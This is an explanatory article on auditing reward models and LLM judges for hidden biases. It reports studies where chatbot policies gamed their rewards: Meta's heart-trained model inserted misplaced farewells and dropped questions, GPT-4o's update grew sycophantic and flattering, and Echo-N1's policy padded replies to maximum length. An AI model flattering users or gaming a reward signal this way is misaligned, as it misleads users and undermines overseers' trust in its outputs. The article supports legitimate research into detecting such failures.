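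*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested language-model judges and reward models for 12 biases and found several serious ones in both Skywork-V2-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a reward model and a judge share a bias, their agreement is not evidence that a feature should be rewarded.

Replacing the judge with people only at the end would not solve this, because the program discards the features the judge rates highest in every round. A feature that both the judge and the reward model favor may therefore never reach the final list. An auditor interested in warmth could drop the judge, search for whatever raises the reward, and have people assess the features that remain. Ten features per topic, with 30 pairs per feature and three people per pair, would require 900 human judgments per topic.

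The people judging the two replies should also see the user's message. Better still, the auditor could put each remaining marker through the four-cell test, which compares the gain where the marker fits with the gain where it doesn't. A judge that likes apologies in general might still recognise that it makes no sense to apologise to a user who has just been promoted.

RewardExplainer, a method from He and colleagues, starts with pairs of replies that a reward model has scored. It generates possible reasons, called mechanisms, why one reply scored higher than the other, then uses edited replies to test whether each reason changes the score. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it produced six potential reward-hacking mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty. In the tests of hedging, reward models penalised phrases such as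 "I'm not entirely sure". Some reward models may therefore penalise plain doubt but reward doubt expressed with a number, although the two results come from different models.

Checking edits against the reward model's scores doesn't require a judge to dislike the feature, so it can find a bias that LLM judges share. Someone still has to decide whether a mechanism is a fault. A cue that matters in rare situations could easily be absent from only 50 pairs.

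### Cues that the sampled replies lack

Wang and colleagues also tested how often the proposing step finds a bias that is known to exist. They adjusted a reward model's scores to favor one of three features: section headers, lists, or an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly". They then added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

The proposing model could often name the affirmative opening even when the noise was much larger than the planted preference. The share of sampled replies with the feature mattered more. Detection worked best when there was a fair share of replies both with and without it, and worst when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each estimate rests on only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, since the model compares replies and can't identify a feature that doesn't vary among them.

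Misplaced warmth would be hard to find in this step because the samples would contain almost no examples, such as condolences for a promotion, even if the reward model scored them highly. Repeated variation can find features that no sampled reply contains, as it did with triple spaces. With the total number of features held constant, five rounds of variation seemed to work better than one large batch of guesses, but the researchers ran each version only once.

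An auditor could also make the samples more varied by asking some of the models for overly sympathetic replies, or by pasting in replies written for other users. The samples used in the proposing step would then include more misplaced warmth.

### Scoring every token

A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can search all of it without guessing which tokens to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word, part of a word or a symbol. Each model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

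The highest-scoring answers are mostly unsurprising, but they differ between models. Two reward models from the same developer ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first, respectively. One of them gave its lowest scores mainly to words for violence and abuse, and the other to fragments of computer code.

To measure the effect of emotional tone, the researchers used published lists of words that experts had rated from very negative to very positive. Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so going from a pleasant word to a wonderful one raised the score more than going from a terrible word to an unpleasant one.

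Christian and colleagues then asked for the *worst* thing ever. Negative words now scored higher, and on average the slope was steeper among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this reversal. This is evidence against the simplest worry about emotive vocabulary, that these reward models add points for happy words whatever the question.

This is an easy test of context, though, because the prompt names the quality the answer should have. When a user writes "I got promoted!", the reader has to infer that sympathy is out of place. Some answers also scored well on both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", an invented word for realising that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. These are especially interesting to an auditor because a word that scores highly as both the best and the worst thing ever may be getting credit regardless of the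 question.

Word frequency was another cue that an audit of tone would be unlikely to include. Most of the models tended to score more common words higher, even after the study adjusted for how positive the words were. Familiar phrases might benefit in the same way, but the study measured only single tokens.

The researchers also compared the scores with votes from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors ranked "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, and others chose "Compassion" and "Imagination". The reward models seem to rank emotional concepts higher than these voters did. But the website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a differently worded question. The models also placed "Black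 people" thousands of ranks lower than the voters did, which is a more serious problem.

One-token answers can't reveal a preference for "I'm so sorry to hear that", which takes several tokens. With access to the model's weights, a program can search for longer answers. It starts with an arbitrary string, calculates which token swaps would raise the score most, makes one of them, and repeats the process. When Christian and colleagues did this with a small reward model, the highest-scoring strings often contained emojis, and many were ungrammatical. The search finds strings that the model would reward, but a policy kept close to its starting model might never write them.

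For warm wording, an auditor could apply the exhaustive approach to a few thousand stock sentences from chatbot replies instead of the vocabulary. The auditor would score each sentence as a reply to a message about a bereavement and to one about a promotion, then pick out the sentences that score high in both cases. This method would not require a judge or access to the reward model's weights.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

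A reward model can favour warm words for reasons unrelated to its preference data. It may keep some tendencies of its base model, the language model it started from.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored words from a psychological word list that separates agency from communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", are about individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", are about relationships. They used the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

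When the question was positive, reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked communion words higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, and the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was negative. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

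The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any reward training. To measure it, they turned around the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that any two language models define a score:

implied score = β × log(q / p) + a constant,

where p is the probability of a reply under the first model and q its probability under the second. A reward model with these scores would turn the first model into the second.

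Very unlikely tokens cause trouble here. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other, the ratio is 1,000, even though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by how likely the token is on average:

weighted difference = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

When the first model was a small Gemma model and the second was a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest value of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers tried.

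They also trained new reward models on the two small base models, with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained in two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method that preserves more of the base model.

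Communion is not the same as politeness, and a preference for the word "love" in a one-word answer may not carry over to a sympathetic paragraph. Still, the experiment shows that an audit that checks only the labels can miss a bias that comes from the base model. Two developers could train different base models on the same preference pairs, find no excess of warm wording in the pairs, and end up with reward models that score warm words differently. Comparing a reward model with one trained on the same data from another base would reveal the difference.

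### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

An auditor who has the weights can also examine which internal features a score depends on. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Each number is hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes the hidden state as a few active features chosen from a very large set. If x is the hidden state, the encoder calculates

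z = TopK(W₁(x − b)),

where W₁ is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset and TopK sets everything except the K largest values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from what is left:

x̂ = W₂z + b.

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only a few features can be active at once, the network does best if each feature captures something that recurs in text, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most and try to identify what those passages have in common.

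Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around this idea. In the version based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the hidden state has 3,072 numbers, the autoencoder has 16 times as many features, and only 144 can be active for any one text. The team trained the autoencoder on the ends of sentences from web pages, froze its encoder and trained the rest of the reward model on the Skywork preference data. The score is a weighted sum of the features active at the end of the reply:

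score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

A feature with a positive weight raises the score whenever it is active, and anyone can read off the weight.

GPT-4o described each feature based on passages that activated it. It described feature 36785, which has a positive weight of 0.00036, as "guidance and support". One passage that activated this feature ends in "Take care!" and another ends in "feel free to let me know!". The automated search found a similar result for "Hope this helps!" in a different reward model. Both reward models may give some credit for a friendly closing.

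The evidence from the feature is weaker than its description suggests. A third passage that activates it is a remark about storytelling techniques, with no encouragement or offer of help. A closing offer to answer more questions also activates another feature, which GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" and which has about twice the weight. Neither description would lead an auditor straight to this closing formula. The weights alone don't show how much a phrase adds to the score, because that also depends on how strongly the feature is active.

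Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature and found that the scores of good replies to unsafe requests rose, while other scores hardly changed. They did not report the same test for feature 36785. An auditor could test its effect directly by setting its weight to zero, rescoring a set of replies with and without friendly closings, and measuring how much the gap between their scores shrinks.

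Making this reward model interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. But the method describes only the new reward model, so a developer with an existing one would have to train an autoencoder for it. The autoencoder may also fail to learn a feature for the cue that matters. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues had less success finding undesirable features with sparse autoencoders than with their automated search, though they still consider the approach worth pursuing.

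### Training with and without a pair

An auditor who has the training data can find out which preferences a reward model applies to new replies and which it merely remembers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They then calculated

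memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in training) − P(correct choice | pair left out),

where each P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the annotator's choice.

Suppose an annotator preferred the shorter of two replies. If the models give that reply a probability of 0.85 when trained on the pair and 0.35 when not, memorisation is 0.50. The 0.35 is more useful for finding hidden cues, because it means that the general rule the models learned from everyone else's choices favours the reply this annotator rejected. Reading many such pairs could reveal the rule without anyone having to guess it.

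The researchers labelled the replies in about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment. They used 84 features, including four for politeness, 28 for emotion, three for sycophancy and 23 for dialogue acts such as apologising. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from the differences between the two replies and other information about the pair, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

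In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written the replies. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of models that people tended to like, and they did badly on unseen pairs where a person had preferred a less popular model's reply. Fein and colleagues also found a slight preference for particular models' styles. In Community Alignment, all the replies to a prompt came from the same model, so the reward models could not use this cue.

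Length and complexity also mattered. The reward models tended to favour the longer reply in unseen pairs and had to memorise the exceptions. They generalised easily to replies that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between replies showed a similar pattern in PRISM. The chosen replies were typically long, neutral and compliant in pairs that the models got right without training on them, but were brief, sometimes a single word, in the pairs that needed the most memorisation.

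Verhoeven and colleagues do not include politeness or apologies among the influences they single out. This counts against treating polite wording as a leading cause of reward-model error, particularly in PRISM, where participants tended to prefer politer replies and the reward models could have learned the cue. Politeness may still have an effect. Some language models are more polite than others, so the analysis may attribute part of the influence of politeness to model identity. Opposite effects in different situations could also cancel out.

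The sycophancy features as a group also explained little. One of them, accepting the user's framing without question, stood out in both datasets. When only the preferred reply accepted the framing, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs, the opposite of what the usual worry about sycophancy would predict. They had apparently learned no general rule in favour of such replies, so they had to memorise the cases where people chose them. These are associations from five held-out runs per pair. The main experiments used a base model with only a billion parameters, but a reduced run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

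## What chatbots learn when trained on users' approval

A biased reward model affects users once a policy learns to exploit the bias. Some of the clearest evidence comes from chatbots trained on users' own reactions, such as laughter, a heart emoji or a thumbs-up. Users produce these reactions as they chat, so developers can collect far more of them than they could pay annotators to provide. But users normally see only one response to each message and either react or don't, so they have no alternative to compare it with. Their reaction may also depend as much on how the conversation was going as on the response.

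### A politeness classifier as the reward

Researchers were rewarding chatbots for nice wording well before today's assistants existed. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, trained a small chatbot on film dialogue and rewarded it for being polite. The reward came from a classifier trained on the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had collected. If R is the classifier's probability that a reply is polite, training minimised

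loss = imitation loss − β × (R − 0.5) × log p(reply given the conversation).

The imitation loss is low when the chatbot gives a high probability to the line that comes next in the film. The second term makes a reply more likely if R is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below. The classifier's only input was the reply, so the reward could not depend on what the other person had said.

Two crowdworkers rated replies to 300 pieces of dialogue on five-point scales. Average politeness rose from 3.11 to 3.50. The rating for dialogue quality, which covered relevance, rose from 3.42 to 3.54, a difference that could be due to chance. A reward that ignored the conversation therefore did not measurably reduce relevance, probably because the imitation loss still favoured replies that fitted the conversation. A program that only chose among ten stock sentences, such as "thanks for the answer", scored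 3.66 for politeness but 2.99 for quality.

Some replies were still wrong. In one dialogue, the other speaker describes a man's lips twisting into a smile, and the chatbot answers, "your lips are so beautiful", which compliments the wrong person. The classifier also gave "they were in a car accident" a score of 0.10, as if it were rude. Niu and Bansal also tried rewarding a reply only when it was politer than the chatbot's most likely reply. This produced worse replies, and they suspect that this kind of training usually leads to a few generic, very polite replies.

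### Rewards for laughter and good moods

Chatbots can also become more polite when nobody asks them to. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots. They then trained new chatbots on a roughly equal mix of seven measures, none of which directly rewarded polite wording. Five measured the person's behaviour: how positive their words were, whether their mood improved, how often they typed "ha", how much they wrote and how long they stayed. The other two rewarded the chatbot for staying on topic and asking questions.

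Without a KL penalty, the chatbots asked a question in every reply and filled each one to the maximum length, often with nonsense. With the penalty, they wrote plausible sentences but were more cheerful and polite than before. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it for being nice. People tend to return a pleasantry even when it makes little sense, and their thanks count as positive sentiment, which may be how the chatbots began to become more cheerful and polite. The chatbot trained only to make people laugh became the most supportive and cheerful.

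The researchers noticed the change while reading conversations, then measured it by checking which replies contained polite phrases ("please", "thanks", "I'm sorry"), supportive phrases ("you're right", "you're not alone") or cheerful words ("happy", "excited", "great"). The counts confirmed their impression. But a list written after reading the output will contain whatever had become common, so it is a poor guide to how much the rest of the chatbot's language had changed. The researchers also counted "you're right" as supportive whether or not the user was right.

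*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a larger study by the same group, compared the new chatbots with the one they started from. This time the reward also depended partly on the chatbot's own positive tone, so a cheerful style is less surprising. The ratings below are sums of five seven-point scales, and the reactions are in standard deviations from the average.

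| Chatbot | Total rating | Positive reactions from users |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Trained with a KL penalty, first method | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Trained with a KL penalty, second method | 11.30 | 0.25 |

People reacted more positively to the trained chatbots during the conversation but rated them lower afterward. The largest gap in ratings was for diversity, and Jaques and colleagues think the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. The researchers also trained eight chatbots on one measure each. The one rewarded for its own positive tone drew the most positive reactions and had the lowest total rating, although the exact order is uncertain with 40 ratings per chatbot. These models were tiny by current standards. A larger one would probably repeat itself less, but users could still react positively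 during conversations that they later rate poorly.

### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to leave a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to train a chatbot, and tested the chatbot on live users.

The training set had one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response and a label for whether the response received a heart. Since hearts are rare, the researchers over-sampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the examples. The reward model, built on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, outputs the probability p that a response receives a heart. Its loss is −log p for a response with a heart and −log(1 − p) for one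 without.

Training on reactions to single responses differs from Bradley–Terry training, where both responses answer the same prompt and the effect of the prompt largely cancels out. If people who chat for companionship leave more hearts, the reward model can learn to score every response in such a chat higher. That does little harm in itself, because all candidate responses to one message gain equally, but the model may also learn to score wording typical of those chats higher. Han and colleagues tested the general approach by breaking up the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and training on single responses. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response. However, those labels still came from annotators who had compared two responses, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when users choose when to react.

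The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, a helpfulness reward model had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3, and each reward model had its own set of prompts. Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
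|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions, compared with baseline | – | about half | about half |
| Response length, compared with baseline | – | +1% | −2% |

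The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million responses to about 1,280. The figure for the moderate version is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they were already most common.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these scores have no natural zero, so the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 are more informative than the percentages. A response that scores 0.25 below another has about a 44% chance of being preferred, so the aggressive version was only somewhat less helpful by this measure.

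### How hearts led to farewells

Users often leave a heart to close a conversation on a good note, and the response they attach it to is often a farewell. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to have a heart, so a reward model that predicts hearts is correct to score them higher. But the user was probably pleased with what came earlier, and a chatbot trained to raise that score can't please users by saying goodbye sooner.

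Selection can spread such a phrase quickly. For each prompt, the policy generated four candidate responses, and the researchers updated it on the one with the highest score. If each candidate independently had a 0.72% chance of containing "bye", and the reward model always scored responses with the word above those without it, 2.8% of the selected responses would contain it after one round. The reward model's actual preference was weaker, and the KL penalty and the other two rewards limited its effect, but training repeated the selection over thousands of steps.

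The resulting farewells often ignored the situation. When a user came back and said hello, one high-scoring response began, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Another user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version replied with a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found that such farewells were most common when the user's message was unclear, which is when a clarifying question would be most useful.

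The loss of questions may matter more than the farewells. In one comparison, a user says the day is going badly. The baseline offers to listen and asks what is on the user's mind. The response with the higher heart score omits that question, adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Asking about a person's feelings is one of EPITOME's three mechanisms of empathy, so rewarding hearts can make a chatbot sound warmer while removing part of what makes a reply empathic. Some of the lost questions were routine, such as "How can I help you further?", and few users would miss them.

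The policy learned a warmer tone, apparently by replacing questions with good wishes. A sentiment classifier found its responses more positive, and the researchers saw more exclamation marks and described the style as "bubbly". Length can't explain the change, because the responses stayed within 2% of their original length and the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with length.

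Han and colleagues examined responses by hand and reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the counts show that the moderate version's use of "bye" had already nearly tripled. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and about three-fifths of its increase in farewells, so most of the increase in farewells came with the first small weight.

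### Do more hearts mean a better chatbot?

Han and colleagues give two reasons for trusting hearts as a measure of satisfaction. The first is that hearts correlate with retention, measured by whether a new user is still active in the second week. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

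This is an association across users. People who like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more often, in which case extra hearts would not make anyone stay. Even if the link were causal, the aggressive version's increase of 0.028 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The researchers report no retention results for the three versions.

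Their second reason is stronger. For ten earlier chatbot versions, none trained on hearts, they compared the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the true correlation is unlikely to be below about 0.8. The reward model also predicted the live gains fairly well for the versions optimised for its score. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error for the live gains.

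The reward model predicted hearts well, and a policy trained on it received more of them, so this was not ordinary over-optimisation. A better reward model of the same kind would have helped little with the farewells and the lost questions, because hearts were an incomplete target.

Many of the responses to which users gave hearts were factual answers they had apparently taken to be correct, yet the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Users may not have known which answers were right, or tone may have been much easier than factual accuracy for a model of that size to learn. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They recommend using it as a check before release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

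A later Meta project relied less on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The team also tried to predict hearts, thumbs ratings, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, which they used to select examples for fine-tuning. They call reinforcement learning on such signals an open research question. Rewarding continued conversation should at least discourage early goodbyes, but it could also favour responses that keep people chatting for no good reason.

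### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable also involved users' reactions, but the evidence for their role is weaker. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

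OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

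OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it fits Meta's experiment, where even a small weight on approval changed the chatbot's manner. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't go as far as the common summary that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. The company published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

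According to OpenAI, testing missed the problem partly because none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small live test liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it. Such live tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery, a reward and a test that both use these ratings will share the error, much as a reward model and an LLM judge can share a bias. The good result in the live test was therefore weak evidence that the new reward was harmless.

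OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It would also give more weight to testers' impressions and send some updates to volunteers first. In its earlier post, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback, to steer training and the standing instructions away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several personalities. Both posts describe planned changes and include no later measurements of how well they worked.

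### Tracing a habit to a reward by counting words

Word counts helped OpenAI solve a problem with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere.

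The investigators then compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This gave them strong reason to investigate that reward, although responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Scoring the same response with and without the word would have tested the effect of the word itself.

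The reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to responses written without them, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written responses as examples for later training can reinforce such a habit. So if an auditor finds a stock condolence in technical answers, the cause could be a reward meant for emotional conversations rather than the reward for technical answers.

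Nie and colleagues built this kind of counting into training. They track length, emojis, formatting and phrases such as "I feel like" in three places: preferred and rejected responses, the candidates that rejection sampling keeps and discards, and the model's output after each stage of training. Tracking the first two can reveal a bias before the policy has learned it. But most of their measures depend only on the response, so they cannot distinguish a fitting emoji from a misplaced one.

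The team's twelfth version shows why counts need to be read alongside other evidence. It won 70.7% of reward-model comparisons with its predecessor on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. In the live test, active users' measured engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 had been among the most successful, so the emoji count was a reason to look closer but would not have identified the bad version. The team now treats a large gap between the two comparisons, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

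### What to count during training

An auditor can draw up a list before training starts and run the same prompts through the starting model and every saved version of the policy.

| Count | Reason to track it | How to check whether it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Farewells and good wishes | "Bye" nearly quadrupled in Meta's aggressive version | Was the user leaving? |
| Questions at the end of a response | They halved in both versions trained on hearts | Had the user left something important unclear? |
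| Apologies and thanks | Chatbots trained on people's reactions became more polite | Was there something to apologise for or be thankful for? |
| Supportive phrases such as "you're right" | They can turn into agreement with a mistaken user | Was the user right? |
| Cheerful words, exclamation marks and emojis | They rose when Meta trained on hearts, and emojis jumped in its character models | Was the news good, or the chat playful? |
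| Response length | A change could explain changes in the other counts | Did the user ask for more or less detail? |
| Repeated openings and closings | They catch stock phrases missing from the list | Would the sentence suit almost any message? |

The last column matters because a total can hide the error. Suppose users are saying goodbye in 1% of the test conversations and the policy says goodbye in 2.8% of its responses. Even if it says goodbye to every user who is leaving, at least 18 of every 28 farewells go to someone who isn't. Splitting the counts by situation also shows whether apologies have risen only after bad news, which might be an improvement, or after promotions as well.

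Measuring changes in the use of rare phrases requires large samples. With 1,000 responses from each version, an auditor could just distinguish a rate of 0.72% from one of 2.0%. Distinguishing 2.0% from 2.8% takes about 3,000 from each. Both tests take few resources compared with a training run, since a program counts the phrases and people need to read only the responses it picks out.

The auditor should also compare how often the trained model and the starting model use each word and short phrase, because nobody would have put "goblin" on a list of words to check. Someone still has to read the results in context. When OpenAI searched its training data for similar tics, it found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

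## What happens when a learned judge of empathy is the reward

Hearts and thumbs-up record whether a user was pleased, which is only loosely related to whether the reply showed empathy. A developer can instead train a model to judge empathy and use its judgments as the reward. Developers usually first measure the judge's held-out accuracy, or how often it picks the better reply in preference pairs kept out of its training. In one of the most detailed accounts of this kind of training, held-out accuracy poorly predicted how the training turned out.

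### An empathy scorer with 98% accuracy

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the start-up NatureSelect used reinforcement learning to make a companion chatbot more empathetic. To create preference pairs, the researchers gave conversations in which a user needed empathy to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini inferred what the user wanted, wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5. The conversations' original annotators checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into a polished "golden" version, which the researchers paired with a lower-scoring reply.

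They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a single score, on these pairs. It picked the better reply in 98% of held-out pairs, which looks excellent next to the accuracy of about 72% for the reward model that Sharma and colleagues compared with their regression on HH-RLHF. On pairs with replies from Kimi K2, a language model that wrote none of the training pairs, WorldPM was right 78% of the time.

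When the researchers used WorldPM as the reward, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. This happened with both training algorithms they tried. The score rose with the length, regardless of what the replies said.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the training pairs. They had kept only high-scoring replies as the preferred ones, and these were typically longer than the rejected ones. A manual check confirmed that the longer replies were often better, so the labels were mostly sound, but WorldPM had apparently learned to treat length as the main sign of quality.

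An accuracy of 98% can hide this. Suppose the longer reply is better in 950 of 1,000 held-out pairs. A program that always picks the longer reply scores 95%. A reward model that gets those 950 pairs and 30 of the other 50 right scores 98%, but it is only 60% accurate when the shorter reply is better. The test pairs probably also contained no replies close to the maximum length. If so, even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the model scores such replies.

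### A judge that reasons in text

The team's alternative was a language model that compares two replies and writes out its reasoning before picking one. Its instructions are to infer the user's profile and preferences from the conversation, then assess how well each reply shows understanding of the user's experience, offers emotional support and avoids pushing the user towards a goal.

The larger, 32-billion-parameter version of this judge was right on 93.3% of held-out pairs and 69.0% of the Kimi K2 pairs. The researchers counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right reply in both orders. Scored on one order at a time, its accuracy could have been as high as 96.7% on the held-out pairs and 84.5% on the Kimi K2 pairs. WorldPM was still more accurate on the held-out pairs, but the results on the Kimi K2 pairs are too close to rank the two.

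The reasoning judge worked much better as a reward. The policy's reward rose steadily, with no sudden jump and no drift towards the maximum length. But the two runs differed in more than written reasoning. The reasoning judge compared each reply with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, whereas WorldPM could score a reply without a reference, on an open-ended scale. Zhang and colleagues also mention a second reward, for sounding human, but only when describing the run with the reasoning judge. The comparison therefore can't show how much the reasoning helped.

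The reasoning judge was also trained with reinforcement learning, and that training could go wrong too. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy on held-out pairs declined. When they multiplied the reward by a score for the quality of the written reasoning, accuracy kept improving.

### Reference answers and yes/no rewards

The researchers tested two of the other differences on WorldPM. When the raw score was the reward, the policy's replies began to grow uncontrollably longer after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the estimated probability that the policy's reply beat a fixed, high-scoring reference answer, this growth began at about 4,000. Turning that probability into a yes/no reward delayed it further, though they give no figure. They report no repeated runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

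These changes would probably delay the problem without solving it. Suppose WorldPM computes the probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, as models of this kind usually do, and the reference answer scores 3.

| Invented reply | Raw score | Probability of beating the reference | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Very long | 8 | 0.99 | 1 |

GRPO, one of the algorithms the team used, samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With raw scores, the average is 4.7, so only the very long reply becomes more likely. With probabilities, the average is 0.66, so the medium reply gains too, though less than the very long one. With yes/no rewards, the two gain equally, so training doesn't favor the longer one.

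But none of these changes alters how WorldPM ranks replies to the same message. A reply that falls just short of the reference can still earn the reward by getting longer. If the scorer also gave undeserved credit for apologies, a yes/no reward would limit how many are worth adding, but one misplaced apology could still be enough to beat the reference.

### A human-likeness judge that ignores the conversation

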